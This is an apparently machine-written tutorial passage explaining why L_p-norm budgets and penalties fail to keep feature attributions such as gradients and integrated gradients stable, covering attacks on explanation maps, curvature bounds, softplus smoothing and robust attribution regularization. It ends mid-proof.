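# Why L_p-norm bounds fail to protect feature attributions

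## Feature attributions, norms and attacks on explanations

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the image. A pathologist might use such a map to check whether a network that labelled a tissue image malignant relied on the suspicious cells or on something irrelevant at the edge of the slide.

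That kind of check depends on a stable map. Most researchers in this area assume that two images that people can't tell apart, and that the network labels the same way, should produce roughly the same map, though some dispute this. With ordinary networks, such images often produce different maps. Many proposed defences rely on keeping an L_p norm, one of a family of measures of a vector's size, small. They cover only inputs a short distance away, or they train the network so that the attribution moves only a short distance. Neither limit guarantees a stable explanation.

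### From gradients to integrated gradients

A classifier takes an input x with d features and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. Here f_y(x) denotes the logit of class y, and g(x) denotes the attribution, a vector of d scores.

In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the features, and each weight can be read directly as an attribution because it is the amount by which the output rises when that feature rises by one. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given input, the gradient at that input, the vector of partial derivatives ∂f_y/∂x_i, serves the same purpose. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this idea to deep image classifiers as the saliency map, which *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera et al., 2021) defines as the absolute value of the gradient at the input.

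The gradient can mislead because it describes a function only near a single point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so a gradient attribution gives no credit to the only feature.

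Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), compares x with a baseline input a that stands for the absence of any features. For images this is usually a black image. IG averages the gradients at all points on the straight line from a to x, and multiplies the average for each feature by the distance which that feature travelled:

$$g(x)_i = (x_i - a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y(a+\alpha(x-a))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

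In the one-input network, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is ½, the feature moved by 2, and IG gives it a score of 1. (In practice a sum over somewhere between 20 and 300 points replaces the integral.)

That score of 1 equals the whole change in the output, which is no accident. By the chain rule, f_y changes along the line at the rate Σ_i (x_i − a_i) ∂f_y/∂x_i. Integrating this rate from one end of the line to the other gives the total change in the output. Integrating it term by term gives the IG scores. So

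$$\sum_i g(x)_i = f_y(x) - f_y(a)$$

This property, called completeness, fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. The attributions (4, 3, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 2, 1) both add up to 10, so an input change could turn one into the other without changing the network's output.

The scores also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 at the input (1, 1). IG gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0), where only the second feature changes. Both attributions are correct for their own baselines, so comparing the attributions of two inputs requires holding the baseline fixed. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1), which adds up to 2 although the output is 1.

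Much of the work on stable attributions uses IG, partly because of the axioms it satisfies. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only IG satisfies a short list of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and prove four new characterisations. One of them uses linearity, completeness, symmetric monotonicity and the "dummy" axiom, under which a feature that the model ignores scores zero. None of these properties limits how much attributions can differ between neighbouring inputs, so IG can satisfy all of them and still change a great deal between an image and a near-copy of it.

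### Norms, and the two places where they enter

For a vector v with entries v_1, …, v_d, three norms are in common use:

- L_1, the sum of the absolute values, Σ|v_i|
- L_2, the ordinary length, √(Σv_i²)
- L_∞, the largest absolute value, max|v_i|

The first two are cases of the general L_p norm, (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p), and L_∞ is its limit as p grows. The three norms can differ greatly for the same change. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 255. If every value changes by 8, the change has an L_∞ norm of 8, an L_2 norm of about 3,100 and an L_1 norm of about 1.2 million.

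The input ball around x is the set of inputs whose L_p distance from x is at most some budget ε. With L_∞ and ε = 8, it contains every image in which no value differs from the original by more than 8. The ball only roughly approximates the set of inputs that look the same as x to a person. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses L_∞ balls in its experiments and calls more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for future research.

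Norms enter this subject in two places, and everything that follows depends on keeping them apart.

- The size of the input change, ‖x′ − x‖_p, limits what an attacker may do. Its unit is pixel intensity, and whoever defines the threat chooses the budget ε in advance.
- The attribution distance, ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖_p, measures what happened to the explanation. For IG its unit is that of the model's output. Nobody can simply set it, though a defender can try to train it down.

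The input change and the attribution change both have one entry per pixel, and their norms are written the same way, so they are easy to confuse. The Lipschitz condition, which Sarpong and Commey list among the stability properties for attributions, relates the two: ‖g(x_1) − g(x_2)‖ ≤ L‖x_1 − x_2‖ for all pairs of inputs. The norm on the left is the attribution distance, the norm on the right is the size of the input change, and L is a constant that depends on the model and the attribution method. Without a usable value of L, a small input budget gives no control over the attribution, and Sarpong and Commey note that raw gradient saliency does not satisfy the condition in practice. Even a small attribution distance is only a distance between two vectors, whereas a person looking at a heat map sees which pixels are brightest.

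### Comparing two attributions

Other measures get closer to what a reader of the map would notice. Write u and v for two attributions of the same length.

Cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖₂‖v‖₂), depends only on the angle between the attribution vectors u and v. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores the vectors' lengths, so doubling every score in v does not change it.

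Kendall's τ depends only on the order of the scores. Go through all d(d − 1)/2 pairs of features, count +1 for every pair that u and v rank in the same order and −1 for every pair that they rank in opposite order, and divide by the number of pairs. In the form that Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, give:

$$\tau(u,v) = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(u_i-u_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i-v_j)$$

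Top-k intersection, a cruder measure, is the fraction of the k highest-scored features in u that are also among the k highest-scored in v.

Now take u = (4, 3, 2, 1) and v = (3, 4, 2, 1), so that the two leading features have swapped places.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L_1 distance | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 | 2 |
| L_2 distance | √(1 + 1) | 1.414 |
| L_∞ distance | largest single difference | 1 |
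| Cosine similarity | 29 / (√30 · √30) | 0.967 |
| Kendall's τ | (5 − 1) / 6 | 0.667 |
| Top-1 intersection | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Top-2 intersection | 2 of 2 | 1 |

The most important feature differs between the two vectors, but the top two features are the same in both. The angle between the vectors is only about 15 degrees. Which of these measures to trust most is a separate question.

### The attack on attributions

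Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the worry about unstable explanations into an optimisation problem. (Ghorbani and colleagues published the final version in the AAAI conference proceedings in July 2019.) Given an image x, find the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(g(x),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\;\; \text{class}(x+\delta)=\text{class}(x)$$

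An ordinary adversarial attack is meant to change the predicted class. Here the second constraint keeps the predicted class fixed, so the person reading the explanation sees what looks like the same image with the same label. The norm in the problem applies to the input. D can be any measure of how much the explanation changed, not only an attribution distance.

Ghorbani and colleagues use several versions of D. Their top-k attack lowers the total score of the k pixels that originally ranked highest. Their mass-centre attack moves the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible. A targeted version, in the later text, shifts the scores towards a region the attacker picks. They first normalise each map by taking absolute values and dividing by the sum, so that scaling the whole map does not help an attack.

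The attack runs for 300 steps. Each step shifts every pixel value by 0.5, up or down, in whichever direction raises D, and then clips the image back into the input ball. The attacker keeps the version with the largest D among those that still have the original label. Raising D requires the derivative of an attribution, which for gradient-based methods means a second derivative of the network. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they computed the attack. The resulting images also worked against the original ReLU network.

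They tried this on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with a pre-trained SqueezeNet, and on the small images of CIFAR-10 with a network of their own. They computed attributions with the plain gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference activation back through the layers. As a control, they added random noise that changed each pixel by plus or minus ε.

Even with random noise at ε = 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The deliberate attacks had a much larger effect, and changed the maps significantly even at ε = 2. In the paper's opening examples, the network became more confident of the unchanged label while the map became meaningless. In another example, the targeted attack moved the focus of the map from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. IG was the most robust of the three methods,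 and maps were more robust for CIFAR-10 images than for the larger ImageNet ones.

The noise result needs careful interpretation because Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise changed local pockets of the maps without substantially changing their overall shape. When many pixels have nearly equal scores, a top-1,000 count can presumably collapse even if the map looks much the same. The mass-centre attack is harder to discount in this way because displacement of the centre of mass was the measure that best matched people's impression of how much a map had changed.

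Ghorbani and colleagues plot the average results of their deliberate attacks as curves. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives figures for the same family of attacks against IG on ordinarily trained networks. On Flower, a dataset of flower photographs, 8.12% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, and Kendall's τ was 0.498. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, 46.6% of the top 100 stayed, but τ was only 0.176. Flower therefore looks worse than MNIST by top-k overlap but better by τ, although the different values of k make the comparison slightly less clear. For one photograph of a windflower, only one of the original top 1,000 pixels remained.

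Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the ranks themselves. Chen and colleagues use τ instead because Spearman's correlation was often too high given the visible similarity on two of the four datasets. In the four-feature example above, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and τ is 0.667.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) still measures robustness by the worst-case change in attribution for each sample and treats second-order gradients as a major computational burden. Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the attribution methods for these changes, because the gradient map of the perturbed image correctly describes the network at that image. The network's gradient changes because the function bends sharply even within a tiny ball around the original image.

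### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks that change the label, and several defences of attributions build on it. It trains the network on the version of each image within its input ball that has the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)], where θ is the network's weights, L is the loss and δ is any change within the ball. The inner maximisation is an attack, which they carry out with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a point in the ball, takes repeated steps that raise the loss, and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that PGD produces. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had earlier used a single attack step, which cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Under the strongest attacks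 that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks still classified more than 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The loss depends only on the class scores and the true label, so g(x) does not appear in the objective.

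## How a small input change can turn an attribution

Even if adversarial training kept every class score nearly constant throughout the ball, the gradient could still differ greatly from one input to the next, because bounding a function's values does not bound its slope. For example, the wave a·sin(ωt) stays between −a and a, but its slope reaches aω. Halving a and quadrupling ω halves the wave's range but doubles its steepest slope.

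### A steady output with an unsteady gradient

Take a model with two features:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(200x_2), \qquad \nabla f = \big(1,\; 2\cos(200x_2)\big)$$

The second feature can move the output by at most 0.01 in either direction, but its gradient entry varies between −2 and 2.

| x₂ | Output, with x₁ = 1 | Gradient | Angle to the first gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | 0° |
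| π/400 ≈ 0.008 | 1.01 | (1, 0) | 63° |
| π/200 ≈ 0.016 | 1 | (1, −2) | 127° |

The output is the same at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = π/200, but the gradients at these two points are 127 degrees apart, because the cosine between them is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. Halfway between the points, the second feature's score has fallen from the highest to zero, so the first feature ranks highest.

A reader could miss this change if the saliency map shows absolute values, as many do. Such a map shows (1, 2) at both ends of the move, so a reader who compares only the ends would see no change. At the halfway point, however, even this map has a different top feature.

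Real images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, so the network's outputs on them constrain the gradient even less. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a theorem that a function defined on a surface inside a larger space can be extended to the whole space with any choice of derivatives at right angles to the surface. If realistic images form such a surface, fixing the network's output on every one of them still leaves that part of the gradient undetermined. The theorem concerns changes to the model rather than to the input, but in both cases the outputs don't fully determine the gradient.

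### Input curvature

What does limit the gradient's movement is input curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. The input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, measures it. For a small input change δ, a first-order expansion of the gradient gives

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta$$

Ghorbani and colleagues used this approximation to explain why their attacks worked. In a linear model H is zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere and cannot be attacked. In any other model, the attacker looks for a δ that makes Hδ as large as possible. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) state in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* that, to first order, a perturbation within an L_2 ball can change the gradient by at most the ball's radius times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. The same input budget therefore allows a larger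 change in the attribution where curvature is higher.

The approximation uses the curvature at x alone, and that can mislead badly. In the sine example, the only nonzero second derivative is −400 sin(200x₂), which is zero at x₂ = 0. The first-order formula predicts no change in the gradient, just where a step of 0.016 turns it by 127 degrees. An exact formula has to add up the curvature along the whole way:

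$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt$$

For the sine example, the integral is −4, which takes the second entry from 2 to −2 as expected. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders et al., 2020) derives a bound from an integral of this kind. If the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds H*, the gradient can't change by more than H* times the length of the path between the two inputs. In the example, H* is 400 and the path is 0.0157 long, so the bound is 6.3, while the true change is 4. Curvature anywhere in the ball can affect the gradient, so low curvature at the original image doesn't guarantee that the gradient will be stable nearby.

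The number of features matters too, at least when the budget is an L_∞ norm. Ghorbani and colleagues work this out for a single unit, f(x) = s(w·x), where w is a vector of weights and s is a nonlinear function. The gradient is s′(w·x)w, and to first order a change δ alters every score by the same relative amount, (w·δ)s″/s′. An attacker who can change each feature by ε gives each change the same sign as its weight, so w·δ equals ε‖w‖₁. If w has length 1 and all its entries are equally large, ‖w‖₁ is √d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, so changes too small to see add up to a w·δ of 388ε.

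With a single unit, however, all the scores change by the same factor, so the gradient gets longer or shorter but keeps its direction (for any s that always increases). The normalisation that Ghorbani and colleagues apply to their maps cancels such a change entirely. A network needs at least two units with different weights to turn the gradient.

In larger networks, the perturbation that does the most damage to the attribution map can differ from the one that does the most damage to the label. In the single unit, the same δ does both. Ghorbani and colleagues show analytically that this stops being true with two layers, and they measured the angle between the most damaging direction for the map and the most damaging direction for the label on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal, so a network may be stable in the directions that threaten its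 label while its gradient still changes sharply in others.

### When integrated gradients is steadier

IG barely moves in the sine example. The function is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms f_i(x_i) with one feature in each. The partial derivative for feature i then depends on that feature alone, and the integral in the definition of IG undoes the differentiation:

$$g(x)_i = (x_i-a_i)\int_0^1 f_i'\big(a_i+\alpha(x_i-a_i)\big)\,d\alpha = f_i(x_i)-f_i(a_i)$$

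For an additive function, IG gives each feature exactly the output change it caused. From the baseline (0, 0), with x₁ = 1, the attribution is (1, 0) at x₂ = 0, (1, 0.01) at x₂ = π/400 and (1, 0) at x₂ = π/200. The largest angle between any two of these is about half a degree. So if an additive function's terms are steady, its IG attribution is steady too.

Neural networks are not additive. To see what can go wrong, differentiate the score of feature i with respect to a different feature j:

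$$\frac{\partial g(x)_i}{\partial x_j} = (x_i-a_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f_y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(a+\alpha(x-a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

The factor α appears because a change in x moves the point a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input by only α times that change. Points near the baseline hardly move, so curvature near the input counts most. When j = i, the derivative has an extra term, the average of ∂f_y/∂x_i along the line.

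Changing one feature can alter another's score through the mixed second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of feature i depends on the value of feature j. These derivatives contribute along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and they most affect the scores of features far from their baseline values. Because of completeness, an attacker who keeps the output constant can only shift credit between features, and the mixed derivatives make this possible.

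A slight change to the sine example is enough to bring it about:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin\big(200(x_1-x_2)\big)$$

The wave now depends on the difference between the features. With (0, 0) as the baseline and (1, 1) as the input, x₁ − x₂ is zero everywhere on the line between them. The gradient is therefore (3, −1) along the whole line, so averaging doesn't reduce the wave's effect, and IG is also (3, −1). If x₁ rises by 0.0118 and x₂ falls by the same amount, the line to the new input crosses three quarters of a wave, and most of the wave's contribution cancels. IG becomes roughly (0.58, 1.41). The output changes only from 2 to 1.99, but the top feature changes and the attribution turns by 86 degrees.

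Wang and colleagues describe the same geometry in a small ReLU network. Two neighbouring inputs can sit on opposite sides of a ridge in the output, so the straight lines from the baseline to each input pass through regions with very different gradients. Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attack on the plain gradient carries over to IG, which would avoid the extra computation of differentiating through a whole line of gradients. On 200 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, changes built against the gradient alone also disturbed IG, and disturbed it more than they disturbed maps that average the gradient over random neighbours of the input.

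Still, IG's averaging does make attributions somewhat more stable in ordinary networks. In the 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and correlated the maps before and after. With a standard ReLU network, the mean correlation was 0.32 for the gradient and 0.53 for IG. Even 0.53 is low for a stable explanation, since the noise left the network's output roughly unchanged.

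### Networks that consist of linear pieces

The Hessian seems to be the wrong tool for ReLU networks, where it is zero almost everywhere. The gradient is constant within each linear region of the input space, so the first-order formula would predict perfect stability, but the gradient jumps at the boundaries between regions.

A single ReLU can make an attribution jump. In the earlier one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0.999 to 1.001 raises the output by only 0.001 but drops the feature's gradient score from 1 to 0.

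With two ReLUs the gradient can turn. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) analyse this network:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The gradient is (1, 1)/√2 where only the first unit is active, (1, −1)/√2 where only the second is active, and (√2, 0) where both are active. An input can move between the first two regions along a path where the output stays constant. If the output is c, this path can be as short as about 1.41c, so at an output of 0.01, a move of just over 0.014 can turn the gradient by 90 degrees.

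IG can also change abruptly in this network if the baseline is (0, 0). The units have no bias terms, so shrinking an input towards zero never switches a unit on or off. The whole line from the baseline to the input therefore lies in one region, and IG is the input multiplied by the gradient, feature by feature. Just inside the middle region, next to the boundary where the first unit switches off, IG is (c, 0). Just across that boundary, it is (c/2, c/2). IG has turned by 45 degrees, although the output is the same and the step can be arbitrarily short. In a network with biases, the line usually crosses many regions, and IG averages their gradients in proportion to the length of line in each. A small move then changes those lengths only a little, which is probably much of why IG does better in practice.

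Curvature can still explain how attributions change in ReLU networks if it includes the kinks, where the gradient jumps. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) treat the second derivative of a ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero. The integral of this spike is finite and equals the jump in the gradient, so the integral formula still works. Their bound for ReLU networks depends on the size of the weights and the number of kinks the path crosses. Real ReLU networks have a great many kinks, so the gradient can vary widely within a small ball even though the curvature is zero at almost every point.

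### An attack that reproduces a chosen map

If the gradient is this unconstrained, an attacker may be able to choose the whole map, not just scramble it or push its scores towards one region. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) chose a complete target map in advance and reproduced it. In one example, the manipulated image's explanation shows a written sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

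Their method starts from an image x and a target map t, and uses gradient descent to find an image x′ that minimises

$$\|g(x')-t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|F(x')-F(x)\|^2$$

Here F is the vector of outputs for all classes, and γ sets how heavily the loss penalizes changes to it. The first term moves the explanation towards the target. The second keeps the outputs close to their original values, which is much stricter than requiring the same predicted class. The loss does not limit the size of the input change. Dombrowski and colleagues clip x′ so that it stays a valid image, and check afterwards how closely it resembles the original.

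As in the earlier attacks, they replace ReLU with softplus during the search. Softplus is the function

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

and it comes closer to ReLU as β grows. They raise β from 10 to 100 over the course of the search, then test the finished image on the original ReLU network.

The attack experiments used a pre-trained VGG-16 and 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. Three of the methods use gradients directly: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. The others, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, pass a signal back through the layers under modified rules. Each run took two random images and altered one so that its explanation map resembled the other's. For example, an altered picture of a dog acquired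 the explanation map of a picture of a cat.

The attack worked for all six methods. The maps closely resembled their targets, the altered images looked much like the originals, and the predicted classes did not change. The median change in the output vector was on the order of 10⁻³. Dombrowski and colleagues got similar results for the gradient on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and also manipulated relevance propagation maps on CIFAR-10.

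The six methods include integrated gradients (IG), which matters because its completeness and averaging might have seemed to protect it. The search needs access to the network's weights and takes 500 steps for IG and 1,500 for each of the other methods. It is evidence of what a determined attacker can do, but it gives little information about how much attribution maps change by accident.

### The curvature bound

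Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack with geometry. All inputs that give the same output form a surface in input space, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the attacker keeps the output constant, the altered image lies on the same surface as the original. The gradient can turn over a short distance only if the surface bends sharply.

To make this precise they use the gradient scaled to length 1, n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which keeps only the direction of the attribution. For two inputs p and q on the surface, in a network with softplus units, they prove that

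$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|_2 \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta C\,d(p,q)$$

where λ_max is the strongest bending of the surface anywhere nearby, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The proof has four steps:

1. Differentiating the network twice shows that the Frobenius norm of its Hessian is at most β times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms.
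2. The bending of the surface equals the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.
3. If that length is at least some constant c₀ > 0 throughout the neighbourhood, the bending is at most the limit from step 1 divided by c₀.
4. Adding up the turning of n along the shortest route gives the bound.

Step 2 shows that a short gradient is easy to turn, because the same absolute change is a larger fraction of its length. The formula for H δ does not account for this, which is why the bound needs the condition on c₀. The bound gives no guarantee near inputs where the gradient vanishes.

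Distance along the surface can also be much greater than straight-line distance, so two images may be close in any L_p norm but far apart by the distance the bound uses. In the first sine example, the straight-line distance from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = π/200 is 0.0157, while the path along the curve of equal output is about 0.026 long.

The same example suggests how loose the bound is. The strongest bending of that curve is 400, so the first inequality allows a difference of about 10.5 between the two unit vectors. These vectors differ by 1.79, but no two unit vectors can differ by more than 2, so the bound rules out nothing here. In a deep network, the constant C contains products over all the layers, and if 16 layers each had a weight norm of 10, one such product would be 10¹⁶. The theorem is still useful as a guide, because with the weights fixed, lowering β lowers the limit on how sharply the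 surface can bend. The bound from the 2020 paper rests on the same reasoning but does not require the output to stay exactly constant.

### Softplus smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 that follows from the factor β. They keep the ReLU network for predictions and replace its ReLUs with softplus units with a small β only when they compute the explanation. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4. This bound is 25 at β = 100, where their attack ends, and 0.2 at β = 0.8, which they used to test the defence. They found that a β of around 1 works well.

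Lowering the softplus parameter β on images that had already been manipulated restored the original map for every method considered. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. In 100 targeted attacks of this kind, the smoothed maps resembled their targets much less than the unsmoothed ones did, although the changes to the images were about as visible or more so. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection, but it needs a forward and backward pass for each copy, typically 10 to 50, while softplus smoothing needs one. For a network with a single layer, the two methods provably agree if a suitable noise distribution replaces SmoothGrad's usual one.

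The smoothed map, however, is the gradient of a different function from the one that makes the predictions. If the ReLU network's output bends sharply near an image, smoothing hides it. A pathologist who asks which region of a slide mattered is probably still better off with the smoothed map, but someone checking the exact local behaviour of the deployed network is not.

Training the network with softplus from the start removes the mismatch. In 2020 Dombrowski and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the gradient map survived random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. These are their results for networks without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights:

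| Activation | Test accuracy | Correlation between maps | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 85.75% | 0.32 | not defined |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.61% | 0.34 | 504 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 85.60% | 0.39 | 281 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.60% | 0.61 | 59 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 84.51% | 0.67 | 39 |

The correlation rises as the Hessian norm falls, as the curvature account predicts, and lowering β to 1 barely reduces accuracy. The tradeoff looks worse with moderate weight decay, which most people would use because it improves accuracy. With it, going from ReLU to β = 1 raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.63 but lowered accuracy from 88.63% to 86.80%. The noise is random, so these figures don't show how well the trained networks would withstand a targeted attack.

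Curvature also depends on the network's weights, not only on β. A softplus network with β = 10 can be rewritten as one with β = 1 and exactly the same outputs by multiplying the first layer's weights by 10, dividing the last layer's by 10 and adjusting the biases. Training could therefore in principle undo the smoothing by increasing the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the weight norms stayed much the same across values of β, so the gain in their experiments was real.

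The benefit of replacing kinked activations with smooth ones is less clear in newer architectures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* accepts that input curvature governs the robustness of gradient attributions, but notes that vision transformers already use a smooth activation, GELU, by default. Smoothing the activations can't help such networks much. Other defences lower the curvature by adding a penalty to the training objective.

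## The training objectives of Chen et al. (2019) and what they penalise

Chen and colleagues also add a penalty, but theirs is on the size of an IG vector rather than on curvature. Their method, Robust Attribution Regularization, trains a network to classify well while keeping that vector small for every altered image in the input ball. The vector differs from the change a person would see in the heat map, although later papers often equate the two.

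### The general objective

For training images x with labels y, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big)\Big]$$

θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the loss, N(x, ε) is the input ball and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The size function s turns a vector into a number. ℓ_y is the loss as a function of the image, with the label fixed at y. The vector inside s is the IG of ℓ_y, with the original image x as the baseline and the altered image x′ as the input. Its entries divide the change in the loss among the pixels, and by completeness they add up to ℓ_y(x′) − ℓ_y(x).

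The full framework allows any curve from x to x′ and can assign the scores to neurons in a hidden layer instead of pixels. Chen and colleagues also formulate a version in which an adversary shifts the whole data distribution by a limited amount. They prove that this version leads to a very similar objective for single images, but they don't train with it. Their experiments assign scores to pixels and use the straight line from x to x′, with two choices of s.

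IG-NORM takes s to be the L_1 norm:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)} \big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big]$$

IG-SUM-NORM sets λ to 1 and takes s to be the plain sum of the entries plus β times their L_1 norm. The sum is ℓ_y(x′) − ℓ_y(x), so the loss at x cancels and leaves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x,\varepsilon)} \Big\{\ell(x',y;\theta) + \beta\,\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big\}\Big]$$

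With β = 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. IG-NORM instead trains on the loss at the original image and uses the altered image only in the penalty.

### The attack step and the gradient step

For each batch of images, training alternates between two steps:

1. In the attack step the weights stay fixed, and PGD searches the input ball for an image x* that makes the inner term large. For IG-NORM this term is the L_1 norm of IG(x, x*). For IG-SUM-NORM it is the loss at x* plus β times that norm.
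2. In the gradient step x* stays fixed, and the optimiser changes the weights to lower the objective.

PGD may miss the worst image in the ball, so a low penalty during training does not guarantee a low penalty on the images that PGD did not evaluate.

The training loop has the same structure as adversarial training but needs far more computation. Chen and colleagues approximate the integral in IG by averaging the gradient at m points on the line. Each step then differentiates those m gradients again, with respect to the pixels in the attack step and the weights in the gradient step. On MNIST they used 40 PGD steps with m = 10, and m = 50 in the gradient step, so one update takes 450 gradients per image, all of which must be differentiated again. Adversarial training with the same number of PGD steps takes 41 ordinary gradients. The attack step takes most of the time, so they kept m at 10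 or below there.

### Replacing the norm with a sum

Suppose that s simply adds up the entries, and that λ = 1. Completeness then turns the penalty into a difference between two losses:

$$\ell(x,y) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)\big] = \max_{x'}\,\ell(x',y)$$

The right-hand side is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training therefore does involve attributions in a sense, but only through their sum. Large positive and negative entries can cancel in that sum, so Chen and colleagues accept that adversarial training can control attributions only weakly.

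A variant of the earlier sine example shows how much the entries of IG can cancel. Suppose the loss is ℓ_y = 1 + 0.01 sin(200(x₁ − x₂)), the image is (0.5, 0.5), and each feature can move by at most 0.1. The loss never exceeds 1.01 in this ball, so the sum penalty is only 0.01. On the line from the image to (0.6, 0.6), x₁ − x₂ stays at zero, so the gradient stays at (2, −2) and IG is (0.2, −0.2). These entries add up to zero, but their L_1 norm is 0.4, 40 times the sum penalty.

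In a much smaller ball, with a budget of 0.001, the two penalties are nearly equal: the sum penalty is 0.0039 and the norm penalty is 0.004. The same happens in deep networks, because to first order IG(x, x + δ) is δ multiplied by the gradient, feature by feature. An attacker with an L_∞ budget gains most by giving every δ_i the sign of its partial derivative, which makes every entry positive, so nothing cancels in the sum. Both penalties are then about ε‖∇ℓ_y(x)‖₁. They differ only when the ball is large enough for the gradient to change inside it.

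Chen and colleagues prove that their objective becomes input gradient regularisation if a single gradient at x replaces the integral in IG and s is a suitable power of the L_1 norm. This older method penalises the size of the loss gradient at each training image. The penalty shortens the gradient, which by itself makes the gradient's direction easier to change.

For one-layer networks the sum and the norm coincide exactly, however large the ball. In these models the loss has the form φ(−y w·x), where y is +1 or −1, w is a vector of weights and φ is a differentiable, convex function that never decreases. Logistic regression is an example. The proof runs as follows:

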